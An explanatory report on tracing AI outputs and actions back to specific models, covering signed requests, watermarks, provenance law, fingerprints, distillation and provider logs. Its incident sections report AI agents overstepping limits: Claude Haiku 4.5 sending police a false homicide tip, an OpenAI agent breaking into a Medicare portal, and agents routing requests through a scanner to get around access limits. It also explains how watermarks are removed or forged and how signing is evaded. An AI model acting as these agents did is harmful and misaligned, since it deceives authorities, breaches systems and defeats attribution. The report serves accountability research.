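An uncooperative operator can leave requests unsigned, and as long as most traffic is unsigned, a missing signature does not help identify the sender. An agent can also bypass signing without its operator's knowledge. For example, if only its browser signs requests, those it sends from the command line are unsigned. Agents can also send requests through other services. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues at the nonprofit lab Transluce and elsewhere, 2026) describes agents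 that got around access limits by having a web-security scanner open pages for them. Such a request reaches the target under the scanner's identity, whether or not the agent signed its own request to the scanner.

### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the three sentences Claude submitted, about thirty words in all. In them, Claude offered information about someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description. Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

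Anthropic found Claude's false tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip until then, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

The police could hardly have identified the model on their own. A careful reader might have noticed the missing description, but people send false tips too. If the website kept network addresses, one might have led to Anthropic or a company that rents out servers, but not to Haiku 4.5 specifically. Thirty words is also very little text for a classifier, as Modarres and colleagues' poor results with 50-word passages suggest.

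The police record confirms that someone submitted the tip, but only Anthropic's statement identifies the model. The company had little reason to invent such an embarrassing admission. Other cases are harder to check. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders don't know whose records to compare with its account.

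### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a more serious case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved public and non-public data.

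OpenAI was again the first to find out, by reviewing billions of its own training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it the next day. On 15 September the agency confirmed that the weakness existed. This confirmation made OpenAI's account more credible but didn't independently show who had used the weakness.

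Services Australia might have found the intrusion in its server logs, but there is no sign that it did in those 83 days. Linking the intrusion to OpenAI would have been harder. The email attributed the breach to "an OpenAI model" without giving a version. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, so an outside investigator might have had no matching model to collect reference traces from.

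Working outside OpenAI, Cable and colleagues searched the scanner's public records and found attempts to hack the Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June, a day or two after the Medicare breach. They linked these attempts to a known group of agents by their shared targets, tactics and timing. They could connect the attempts to OpenAI only because the company had already confirmed that the agents were its own. They could not directly link a similar attack on the University of New Mexico's digital library to those agents.

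Transluce was more cautious about attributing a later set of attacks. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes failed hacking attempts on a US Department of Education site and on Library and Archives Canada. The agents that made more than 200,000 requests to the American site seemed to be looking for the answer to a question in one of Google's benchmarks. That suggests a test run, but it doesn't show who ran it, because different developers can use the same benchmark. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) quotes Transluce as saying it does "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", although the tactics are consistent with that attribution.

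Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, was more definite. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the startup attributed data collection from 55 websites to OpenAI's agents after an investigation that began only days earlier. Even if this attribution is right, it identifies the company but not the model checkpoint.

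Operators can also overlook incidents in their own records. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The model in the fourth break-in was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which would have been very hard to establish without Anthropic's records.

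## Watermarks as evidence of origin

A watermark is a statistical signal that a provider's software places in a text, image or recording as a model generates it. A detector with the right key can find the signal later, providing evidence of origin even if the model has no distinctive style. A watermark helps only if the provider added it before any dispute arose.

### Favouring green tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known scheme for text. Before the model picks each token, the software hashes the previous token into a random-looking number and uses that number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, converts the scores into probabilities as usual and draws the next token. Many versions hash several previous tokens together with a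 secret key, so nobody without the key can work out the lists.

With δ = 2, each green token's weight grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the green tokens together had half the probability before, they now have about 88%. The effect is much smaller when the model has only one sensible choice. If "Obama" has a 99% chance of following "Barack" but falls on the red list, its probability drops to about 93% at worst.

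The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt. It works out the lists again and counts the green tokens. If s of T tokens are green, and the green list holds a share g of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

z = (s − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g)).

Text written without knowledge of the lists should contain about gT green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. If 130 of 200 tokens are green and g = 0.5, then z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.24. Without a watermark, a value this high would occur in about one text in 90,000.

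Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the detection threshold at z = 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. They generated about 500 watermarked texts of 200 tokens with a small 2022 model, and the detector identified 98.4% of them. The texts it missed were all in the quarter with the most predictable wording.

The real false-positive rate can be higher than the z-test formula suggests, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls the test imprecise for this reason. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) gives an exact test based on the binomial distribution, which puts the chance of 130 or more green tokens at about 1 in 75,000. Repetition can cause larger errors. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article about Barack Obama gains a green token each time the full name appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues address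 this by counting each repeated phrase only once.

A z-score also gives only half of a likelihood ratio, because it doesn't include how probable the count would be with a watermark. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test, about 80% of the tokens in watermarked texts were green. If every token independently had an 80% chance of being green, a count of 130 green tokens would be about 21 times less probable than without a watermark. A more plausible explanation is that the text was watermarked but someone edited it, or its wording was predictable. If each token in such a text had a 65% chance of being green, a count of 130 would be about 9,300 times as probable as without a watermark.

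### Tournament sampling

The green-list scheme changes the model's probabilities, which can make the writing slightly worse. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's SynthID-Text, which can avoid this by choosing each token through a tournament.

The software hashes the last four tokens with the key and uses the result to score every token in the vocabulary 0 or 1 for each round. In a three-round tournament, it draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so some may be the same token. It pairs them at random, and the candidate with the higher first-round score wins each pair. Ties are broken at random. The four winners meet in a second round with new scores, and the winner of the third round becomes the next token in the text. Most of Dathathri and colleagues' experiments used 30 rounds.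 Drawing candidates one by one would take about a billion draws per token, but the software can calculate the outcome directly instead.

Suppose the model gives "big" and "large" a 50% chance each, and the tournament has one round. Two draws produce one of each word half the time. If the key scores "big" 1 and "large" 0, "big" wins all the mixed pairs and appears 75% of the time. If the scores are reversed, it appears 25% of the time, and if they are equal, 50%. Averaged over all possible keys, "big" still appears half the time, as it would without a watermark. But the winning word's average score is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for unwatermarked text.

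To check a text of T tokens after m rounds, the detector averages all the scores:

Score = (1 / mT) Σ_t Σ_ℓ g_ℓ(x_t, r_t),

where g_ℓ is the score in round ℓ, x_t is the token and r_t is the number from the hash. A result well above 0.5 suggests a watermark.

Researchers call such schemes distortion-free or non-distortionary, but use these terms for several different guarantees. The weakest covers a single token, as in the "big" and "large" example. Stronger ones cover a whole response or a series of responses. Google chose the guarantee for one response, which preserves each response's quality but makes repeated responses to the same question somewhat less varied. A distortionary setting makes the mark easier to detect but lowers quality somewhat.

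In a live test on about 20 million Gemini responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for watermarked and unwatermarked responses differed by 0.02% or less, which is good evidence that users didn't notice the watermark. The accuracy results are less useful for a court because Dathathri and colleagues mostly measured detection at a false-positive rate of 1%, far higher than 3 in 100,000. Their detector can also return no verdict when the score is unclear, which lowers the error rate on the texts it does judge.

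### Marks that carry a version number

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) classifies the green-list scheme as "zero-bit", meaning the mark carries no message, so a detector can show only whether the mark is present. To identify which model version produced a text, a provider could give each version its own key and have the detector try them all.

Each extra key adds another chance of a false match. With 1,000 keys and a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 for each, about 3% of unmarked texts would match at least one. To restore the overall rate to 3 in 100,000, the provider would have to raise the z-score threshold from 4 to about 5.4. A 200-token text would then need 139 green tokens instead of 129. With a million keys, one for each user, the original threshold would produce about 30 false matches per unmarked text.

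A provider could instead write the version number into the text as a string of bits. Suppose it spreads ten bits, enough for 1,024 versions, over 200 tokens, or 20 per bit. The software favours green tokens for a 1 and red tokens for a 0, and the detector reads each bit from the majority colour. If 80% of the tokens are the favoured colour, the detector misreads at least one bit in about 1.6% of texts. If editing lowers that share to 65%, it misreads at least one bit in about 60% of texts. Error-correcting codes would help, but they also require tokens. An edited text may therefore still reveal the provider after its version number has become unreadable.

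### What a match shows

A watermark match shows that a text carries a signal tied to a particular key. If only one provider holds the key, the match is evidence that the text passed through that provider's software. The match identifies a checkpoint only if the provider used a different key or message for each one. If Google used the same key for every Gemini model, a match would not show which Gemini model wrote the text.

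The mark also doesn't show who supplied the content. A student who asks a chatbot to polish an essay may get back marked text full of the student's own ideas. A mark in a talking toy's voice would come from its speech software, which may have no connection with the language model that chose the words. A model trained on marked text can also pick up traces of the mark, an effect researchers call radioactivity.

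A missing watermark usually proves little, because the text may come from a provider that doesn't use watermarks or may have lost its mark in editing. It is more informative if an investigator knows that a provider marks everything and that nobody has altered the text. With a 98.4% detection rate, a missing mark would then be about 60 times less likely in text from that provider than in text from an unmarked source. Investigators rarely know either of those things about a document they receive from someone else.

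### Text that carries little signal

A watermark needs places where the model could reasonably have chosen a different token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard line of code that sums a list of numbers, which a programmer and a model would write in much the same way. This leaves almost no room for a watermark. The same is true when a model recites a famous passage. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that training on human feedback can also reduce variety. The 98.4% detection rate came from a small model without that training, so it may be too optimistic for current chatbots.

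Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts because the expected number of extra green tokens grows in proportion to T, while the random variation grows only with the square root of T. At 80% green, a 200-token text has an expected z of 8.5, but a 40-token text has an expected z of only 3.8 and would usually fall below the threshold. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police was about thirty words long, so a watermark in it might well have gone undetected.

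A watermark can survive light editing. In a 1,000-token text made entirely of green tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that changing 200 tokens would leave z at 6.3 even in the worst case. They estimate that removing the watermark from a long text requires changing at least a quarter of its tokens. That estimate applies to their strict version, which bans red tokens altogether, so fewer changes would remove the ordinary version.

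*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) also notes that a watermark is more robust when its hash uses a shorter window of previous tokens. Editing one token can disturb its own score and the score of each later token whose window includes it, which means up to two scores with a window of one token and up to five with SynthID-Text's window of four.

Paraphrasing weakens the signal further, although Dathathri and colleagues point out that it usually changes the text considerably. Translation replaces every token, so a detector that counts tokens should find no more matches than expected by chance.

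Watermarking is harder for models with published weights, because the watermark is normally part of the software that picks the tokens, and anyone who runs the model can use software without it. Some researchers have instead trained the watermark into the weights. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach and distinguishes it from fingerprints in the weights, which identify the model rather than its text.

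### Forged marks

When blame is at stake, forging a watermark is a more serious problem than removing one, because forgery creates evidence against an innocent provider, while removal deprives an investigator of evidence. The detector's low false-positive rate does not protect against forgery, because it applies only to text written without any knowledge of the watermark, and forgers know something about it.

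Even rare forgery would greatly weaken a watermark match as evidence of origin. With a detection rate of 98.4% and a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, a match has a likelihood ratio of about 33,000. If one in 1,000 disputed texts from other sources carried a forged watermark, the ratio would fall to about 950.

Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarking schemes in *RLSpoofer* and forged one of them in 62% of attempts, compared with about 6% for earlier methods. They didn't test SynthID-Text, so the result doesn't show how easy Google's watermark is to forge.

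Text can be falsely attributed to a provider without anyone forging a watermark. *DualGuard* (2025) warns that when someone inserts harmful content into a genuine watermarked text, the watermark often survives and implicates the provider. Suppose a 200-token answer has 160 green tokens and someone adds a 20-token insult, in which about ten tokens are green by chance. The z-score falls only from 8.5 to 8.1. A watermark that survives editing well is harder to remove, but it also makes this kind of false attribution easier.

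Designers have responded by linking the signal to the text's meaning. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes a scheme by An and colleagues that responds to edits that distort the meaning but not to those that preserve it. *DualGuard* proposes combining a standard signal with an adversarial one to defend against both paraphrasing and forgery. These schemes depend on a program judging meaning correctly, which is difficult because a single added "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Dathathri and colleagues accept that forgery and removal remain open problems and present watermarks as a complement to other methods.

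### Who adds marks and who can check them

Google has the best-documented text watermark, SynthID-Text, which it was using to mark responses in the Gemini chatbot by October 2024. Watermarks are more widespread in other media. OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao also use SynthID's versions for images, video and audio. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that support for Apple is coming.

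In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to anyone who signs in. It accepts images, video and audio, but not text. A positive result means an AI model that uses SynthID probably generated or edited the file (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). By itself, a positive result narrows the source to four companies but doesn't identify a model. A negative result doesn't rule out AI, and Google acknowledges that the detector can very occasionally flag an unmarked file.

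Google hasn't published error rates for the website. In an October 2025 paper, its researchers tested a version of the image watermark made for outside partners. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.72% of marked images after the most damaging alterations tried, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. These results are strong, but they come from Google's own tests. People make about a million SynthID checks a day. If half of those files were unmarked and the same false-positive rate applied, about 500 a day would produce a false match.

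A provider that published the key to its text watermark would let anyone check a text, but would also make forgery much easier. If it keeps the key secret, an opposing expert in court can't repeat the test without the provider's help. A judge could order the provider to run the detector or to give the expert confidential access, but both sides would still rely on a program that the provider controls.

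### Signed metadata

A file can also carry a signed record of its origin in its metadata, the information stored alongside its content. The leading standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The provider's software writes down how it made the file and signs the record. Anyone can check the signature, and changing the record or the content makes the check fail.

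A signed record contains a readable statement, whereas a watermark yields a statistical score. The record can include the provider's name, the exact model and the time of creation, and anyone can verify it without being able to forge it. But, as with signed web requests, the provider could still name the wrong model. The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot of an image does not preserve it, though a watermark in the pixels can survive, and plain text copied from a chat window has nowhere to store it.

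### What the law requires a mark to say

The European Union, California and China all require some AI providers to mark their output, but the rules differ on whether the mark must name the model.

| Rules | Cover text? | Must the mark name the model or version? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Yes | No | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| California AI Transparency Act | No | Yes, the system's name and version number | 2 August 2026 |
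| China's labelling measures | Yes | No, but hidden labels name the provider | 1 September 2025 |

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to make AI output detectable as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a voluntary way to comply. Under the code, images, video and audio need both signed metadata and a watermark, while free-form text needs only a watermark. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), reads the code as exempting texts under 200 tokens. The code encourages providers to record the system's name, the company and the time. They "may" also add the model identifier and version number, so a provider can follow the code fully without revealing which checkpoint produced a file.

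Under the code, anyone who checks a file can ask for a digitally signed result with the time and a hash of the content, which would help show later that nobody had altered the file or the result. A provider that replaces its detector must make sure the new one recognises older marks. Providers may restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, because the results can mislead. They must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that an investigator doesn't have to try each one in turn. Methods that recognise AI output without a mark are optional, because the code's drafters didn't consider them mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

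The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026. That number includes companies that only use AI systems, so it doesn't show how many text generators now watermark their output.

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) applies to publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly users. Images, video and audio from these systems must contain a hidden disclosure, as far as this is feasible and reasonable. The disclosure gives the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent website. Providers must also offer a free detector, and must require any company that licenses their system to keep it able to add the disclosures. The penalty for providers is $5,000 for each day of a violation.

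California's "version number" refers to the system, which may be a whole product rather than a checkpoint. If a provider changed the weights behind an image generator but not the product's version, images from different checkpoints could carry the same number. The unique identifier might then be more useful, if the provider had kept a record linking it to the weights.

From January 2027, websites that offer models for download must not knowingly provide a system that leaves out the disclosures. This would cover some models with published weights, although a user who runs one privately could still switch the marking off. The law doesn't require text to be marked, so it wouldn't help identify the model behind an essay or a chatbot's advice.

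## Tracing a renamed or modified model to its base

A company can sell another firm's model under its own name, with the weights unchanged, fine-tuned on new examples or averaged with another model's weights. The product's name then doesn't show who did most of the training, though that can affect who is responsible. A flaw in the base model may appear in every product built on it, and the base model's licence may forbid commercial use or require credit.

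Xu and colleagues describe two such cases from 2024. In January an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early-access customer. Later that year the team behind Llama3-V admitted building it from another group's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without credit, and withdrew it. Both cases ended in an admission, but without one the original developer has to show the lineage from the models themselves.

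### Secret questions and answers

Before releasing a model, a developer can train a fingerprint into it to help settle later disputes about its origin. The developer writes secret questions with unusual answers and trains the model until it gives those answers reliably. If a suspicious service appears later, the developer asks it the questions. A copy should give the trained answers, and an unrelated model should not. The test needs only ordinary access to the service, but it can't help a developer who released the model without a fingerprint.

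This simple version leaves room for false claims. A dishonest company could ask someone else's model some strange questions, write down the replies and present them as its own secret pairs. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, address this by letting a hash function choose the answers. The owner fixes a list Q of, say, ten questions and a list R of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". The answer to question q_i is then entry number

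last byte of SHA-256(q_i ‖ Q ‖ R),

where ‖ means joining the texts together and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. A byte has 256 possible values, so it always picks one answer from the list. Because the whole list of questions goes into every hash, changing one question reassigns the answers to all of them. To claim a model, the owner reveals both lists, and anyone can recalculate the answers and test the suspect.

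The chance of guessing all ten assigned answers is 1 in 256¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴. However, the method accepts a claim if the suspect model gets only two right, which makes a false claim much easier. Someone who could choose the questions after obtaining the model could keep trying new lists until one passed. An owner would therefore have a stronger case if they had published a dated hash of the lists when the model was released, much as Xi recommends for audit conclusions.

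A thief can also train a second fingerprint into a stolen copy, so that the owner's and the thief's questions both work on it. Russinovich and colleagues propose settling ownership by testing the earliest public version, which should contain only the original owner's fingerprint. This is harder if the owner never released the model publicly, as with Miqu.

The two-of-ten rule has a false-positive rate of about 1 in 22,000 if an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each assigned answer. At a 1 in 100 chance, the rate rises to about 1 in 230. Chatbots often open with words like "Sure", so an owner should measure the chance on unrelated models before relying on the 1 in 22,000 rate.

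### System prompts and further training

Russinovich and colleagues fingerprinted four open-weight models with up to 13 billion parameters by training them to give set answers to certain questions. Some questions were strings of random tokens, and others were natural-sounding questions on rare topics. A system prompt to talk like a pirate, or to discuss only the weather, stopped the fingerprint from working when training had not included varied system prompts. With varied prompts in training, the probability of the right answer stayed above 99% for random questions under all seven test prompts and averaged 82.8% for natural questions. Random questions, however, are easier for a provider to spot and block.

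Two of the models were then fine-tuned on new data. The table shows how many rounds of questions an owner would need for a 99% chance of getting two right answers, with either the least favourable system prompt or no system prompt.

| Model and further training | Random questions | Natural questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained to follow instructions | 2 | 270 |
| The same model, then trained on medical conversations | 6 | 35 |
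| Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained on medical conversations | 25 | 2 |

The fingerprints survived in every case, but repeated questioning gives an unrelated model more chances to match. Before fingerprinting, Llama 3 8B gave the assigned answers to natural questions about once in 2,100 tries. At that rate, an unrelated model would get at least two of ten answers right over 270 rounds about 35% of the time. The 1 in 22,000 figure applies only to a single round, so an owner who needs many rounds should require more than two matches.

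Storing the weights at 8-bit precision barely weakened the fingerprints. Paraphrasing the model's answers before they reached the user weakened the fingerprints much more, but it requires extra processing for every request and can make the service worse.

### Thousands of pairs

Each test reveals some secret questions, which a provider could then block. Having many pairs reduces this problem and also lets an owner put different pairs into each customer's copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the customer who had it. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained 24,576 pairs into one model.

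Their method picks answers that are unlikely but still plausible. For each question, it ranks the possible first tokens by probability and sets aside the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. It then picks at random from the next few. Suppose the probabilities are 50%, 25%, 10%, 4%, 3% and 2%, and the threshold is 80%. The first three tokens add up to 85%, so the method sets them aside and picks one of the other three. The model then completes the answer with its most likely continuation.

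Plausible answers should disturb the model less than nonsense would, but an unrelated model is more likely to give them by chance. If that chance were 3% per question, an unrelated model would pass a test that requires two matches in ten questions about 3.5% of the time. With thousands of pairs, the owner can ask 100 questions and require 20 matches. An unrelated model would then pass about once in 50 billion tests, if its answers were independent.

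Russinovich and colleagues tested this rival method with its default settings. It worked every time under an ordinary system prompt but less than 10% of the time under prompts such as the pirate one. A different training setting raised the latter rate to about 90%, but the model then followed system prompts less reliably.

### Lineage tests without preparation

Researchers have also tried to identify a model's base without relying on a fingerprint added during training. In *Matching Pairs*, Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023) took ten base models, including GPT-2 and Bloom, and one fine-tuned version of each. For each base, they trained a classifier to recognise its answers, then gave the classifier the fine-tuned models' answers. Their best method matched eight of the ten pairs using only queries to the models, while a simpler method that looked for identical answers matched five.

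Because the test used only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the method's accuracy runs from 44% to 97%. The test also doesn't provide a useful false-positive rate for a real dispute, because every base model had a descendant among the ten fine-tuned models.

Comparing the weights is more direct, but it requires access to both models' weights. A simple measure is the cosine similarity between two lists of weights, w and v:

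cos(w, v) = Σ_i w_i v_i / √(Σ_i w_i² × Σ_i v_i²).

The similarity between two models' lists of weights is 1 if the lists are identical. If fine-tuning made a random change one-tenth as large as the original weights, the similarity would still be about 0.995. Two unrelated lists of a million random numbers would typically have a similarity within about 0.001 of zero. But trained weights are not purely random, so an expert would have to measure the false-positive rate on models known to be unrelated.

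Someone can also rearrange a model's weights without changing its answers, which would defeat this simple comparison. More careful methods use quantities that rearrangement doesn't affect. Russinovich and colleagues describe a method that turns a model's weights into a picture, such as the outline of a dog, so that related models produce similar pictures. A jury could easily see the resemblance but would still need to know how often unrelated models produce similar pictures.

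*SeedPrints* (Tong et al., 2026) traces a model to the random weights it had before training. Tong et al. found that these starting weights leave a mark that remains even after long training and changes to the weights. This could help distinguish a modified copy, which shares its base's starting weights, from a model that another developer trained from scratch to behave similarly.

### Palmyra X5

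Writer, an American AI company, markets Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base for it. In 2026, two studies of one-word answers found that Palmyra X5 closely resembles Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Bruckner measured a distance of 0.141 between the two models, almost the same as the median distance of 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers. Parikh used mostly different questions and found that each model was the other's nearest match. The answers to each question favoured Qwen over the next candidate by about ten to one on average.

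Two models being each other's nearest match is weak evidence on its own that one was derived from the other. In any collection of models, the closest two are each other's nearest match, even if every developer trained from scratch. The tiny distance between Palmyra and Qwen is much more striking. But Bruckner compared all 13,530 pairs among 165 models, and a search that large is more likely to turn up a close match by chance than a test of one pair chosen in advance.

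Similar distances can also point to the right base for one model and the wrong base for another. Cogito v2.1, whose developer trained it from a DeepSeek V3 base, was closest to three DeepSeek models, at distances of 0.268 to 0.308. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, yet that model was closer to Qwen models, at 0.303, than to any Llama model. Bruckner attributes this to heavy further training. Palmyra is much closer to Qwen than either of these models is to its nearest match, so a shared base with Qwen is a plausible explanation.

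Both models might instead have learned from the same data or the same third model, or the endpoint might have served something other than the weights Writer calls Palmyra X5. Billed token counts suggest that the endpoint adds hidden text, which could also affect the answers. The distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. Writer's technical report for its next model, Palmyra x6, names another developer's model, GLM-5.2, as the base, but this doesn't show how Writer made X5.

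Comparing the models' weights or examining Writer's training records could settle whether X5 is derived from Qwen. Even if it is, that wouldn't by itself show wrongdoing, because Alibaba published Qwen3's weights for others to use.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns some of the teacher's behavior but copies none of its weights, so it can look like a modified copy. Secret fingerprint questions usually won't reveal distillation, because the student's developer is unlikely to have asked them when collecting the teacher's answers. A weight comparison should find no match if the student started from its own weights. Similar answers from models with unrelated weights may therefore indicate distillation, but shared training data could also explain them.

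The teacher's provider may have better evidence because it can see who collected the outputs. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation. Toner (2026), a researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee in April that there was "strong evidence" of the practice.

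On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI officially accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US companies' models, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that the firms had extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. The firms allegedly got access by several routes, including cloud providers, shared premium subscriptions and grey-market intermediaries that hid where requests came from. The agencies also listed the models each firm had allegedly used. For example, they alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o.

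These are claims about who sent requests to American models, so outsiders can't confirm them by comparing the models' answers. Some of the dates also conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release in early 2025. DeepSeek could have used the data for later updates, but the period the agencies gave would still be wrong.

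China's government rejected the accusations the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed the country's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The ministry urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears". The commerce ministry also called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Both replies came from ministries rather than the six firms. The US agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to the scale, the hidden access and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. Outsiders could check these claims only with the companies'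 account records.

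## Provider records and proofs of which model ran

A provider has to load a particular set of weights to answer a request, so it can record which checkpoint it used. But if the provider is the party under suspicion, its records need support beyond its own word.

### What a log entry needs

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Request identifier | Lets the customer and the provider find the same entry |
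| Time | Shows which checkpoint an alias pointed to |
| Hash of the weights | Identifies the checkpoint, whatever its name |
| Configuration | Records the quantization, temperature, random seed, reasoning setting and software version |
| System prompt | Preserves instructions that the user couldn't see |
| Hashes of the input and output | Tie the entry to one exact exchange |

The hash of the weights is the most important part of a provider's record, because a name like "chat-latest" can point to a new checkpoint within weeks. Responses from a model service usually include an identifier and a model name. OpenAI's chat interface has also returned a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that produced an answer. The provider chooses both the name and the code, and a customer can't check either against the weights.

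Providers may keep the details only briefly, or not at all. Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from many developers, doesn't log requests and answers unless the customer turns logging on, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. In 2025 OpenAI usually deleted API requests and answers after 30 days. The Philadelphia police learned of Claude's false tip 81 days after Claude submitted it. If a customer's agent had sent that tip under a 30-day policy, the provider would probably have deleted its copy by then. A deployer that may be held responsible for its product therefore needs its own log of prompts, answers, model names and billed token counts.

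### Signing entries and publishing hashes

A provider can sign each log entry. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) gives the standard definition of a secure signature, under which nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge a signature on a new message. But the provider has the key, so it could later replace an embarrassing entry and sign the new one.

A provider that publishes a hash of its log every day can't secretly rewrite the log later. To compute the hash, the provider hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash is left. Changing any entry would change this final hash. The structure is called a Merkle tree, and for about a million entries it has 20 levels. To show later that an entry was in the tree, the provider reveals the entry and 20 other hashes, which take up 640 bytes if each is 32 bytes long. Each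 entry should also include a random value. Otherwise, someone could discover a one-word answer from its hash by trying every word.

The provider can still write a false entry. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) rejects signed receipts as proof because they come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. If a reseller ran Gemma and recorded Llama, the signature would still be valid and the published hash would match. Authenticating the log under Rule 901 would show only that it was the reseller's log. The false entry could still be useful, because it would commit the reseller to a specific claim that token bills or a former employee might later disprove.

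Customers who receive signed receipts can also show that an entry is missing. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a system in which each receipt links a call to a particular deployment, and both the provider and the party that forwarded the request keep a copy. The provider must back the receipt with trusted hardware or a mathematical proof.

### Attestation from trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the machine's owner. The hardware produces an attestation by hashing the software it loads and signing the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A customer checks the signature and compares the hash with a published one.

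For an attestation to cover an answer, the attested program must also hash the weights it loads and sign each answer with a key that never leaves the environment. Otherwise, a provider could show a genuine attestation from one machine and send answers from another. For a closed model, the hash shows only that the weights match a reference, which someone must have recorded and linked to the model's name.

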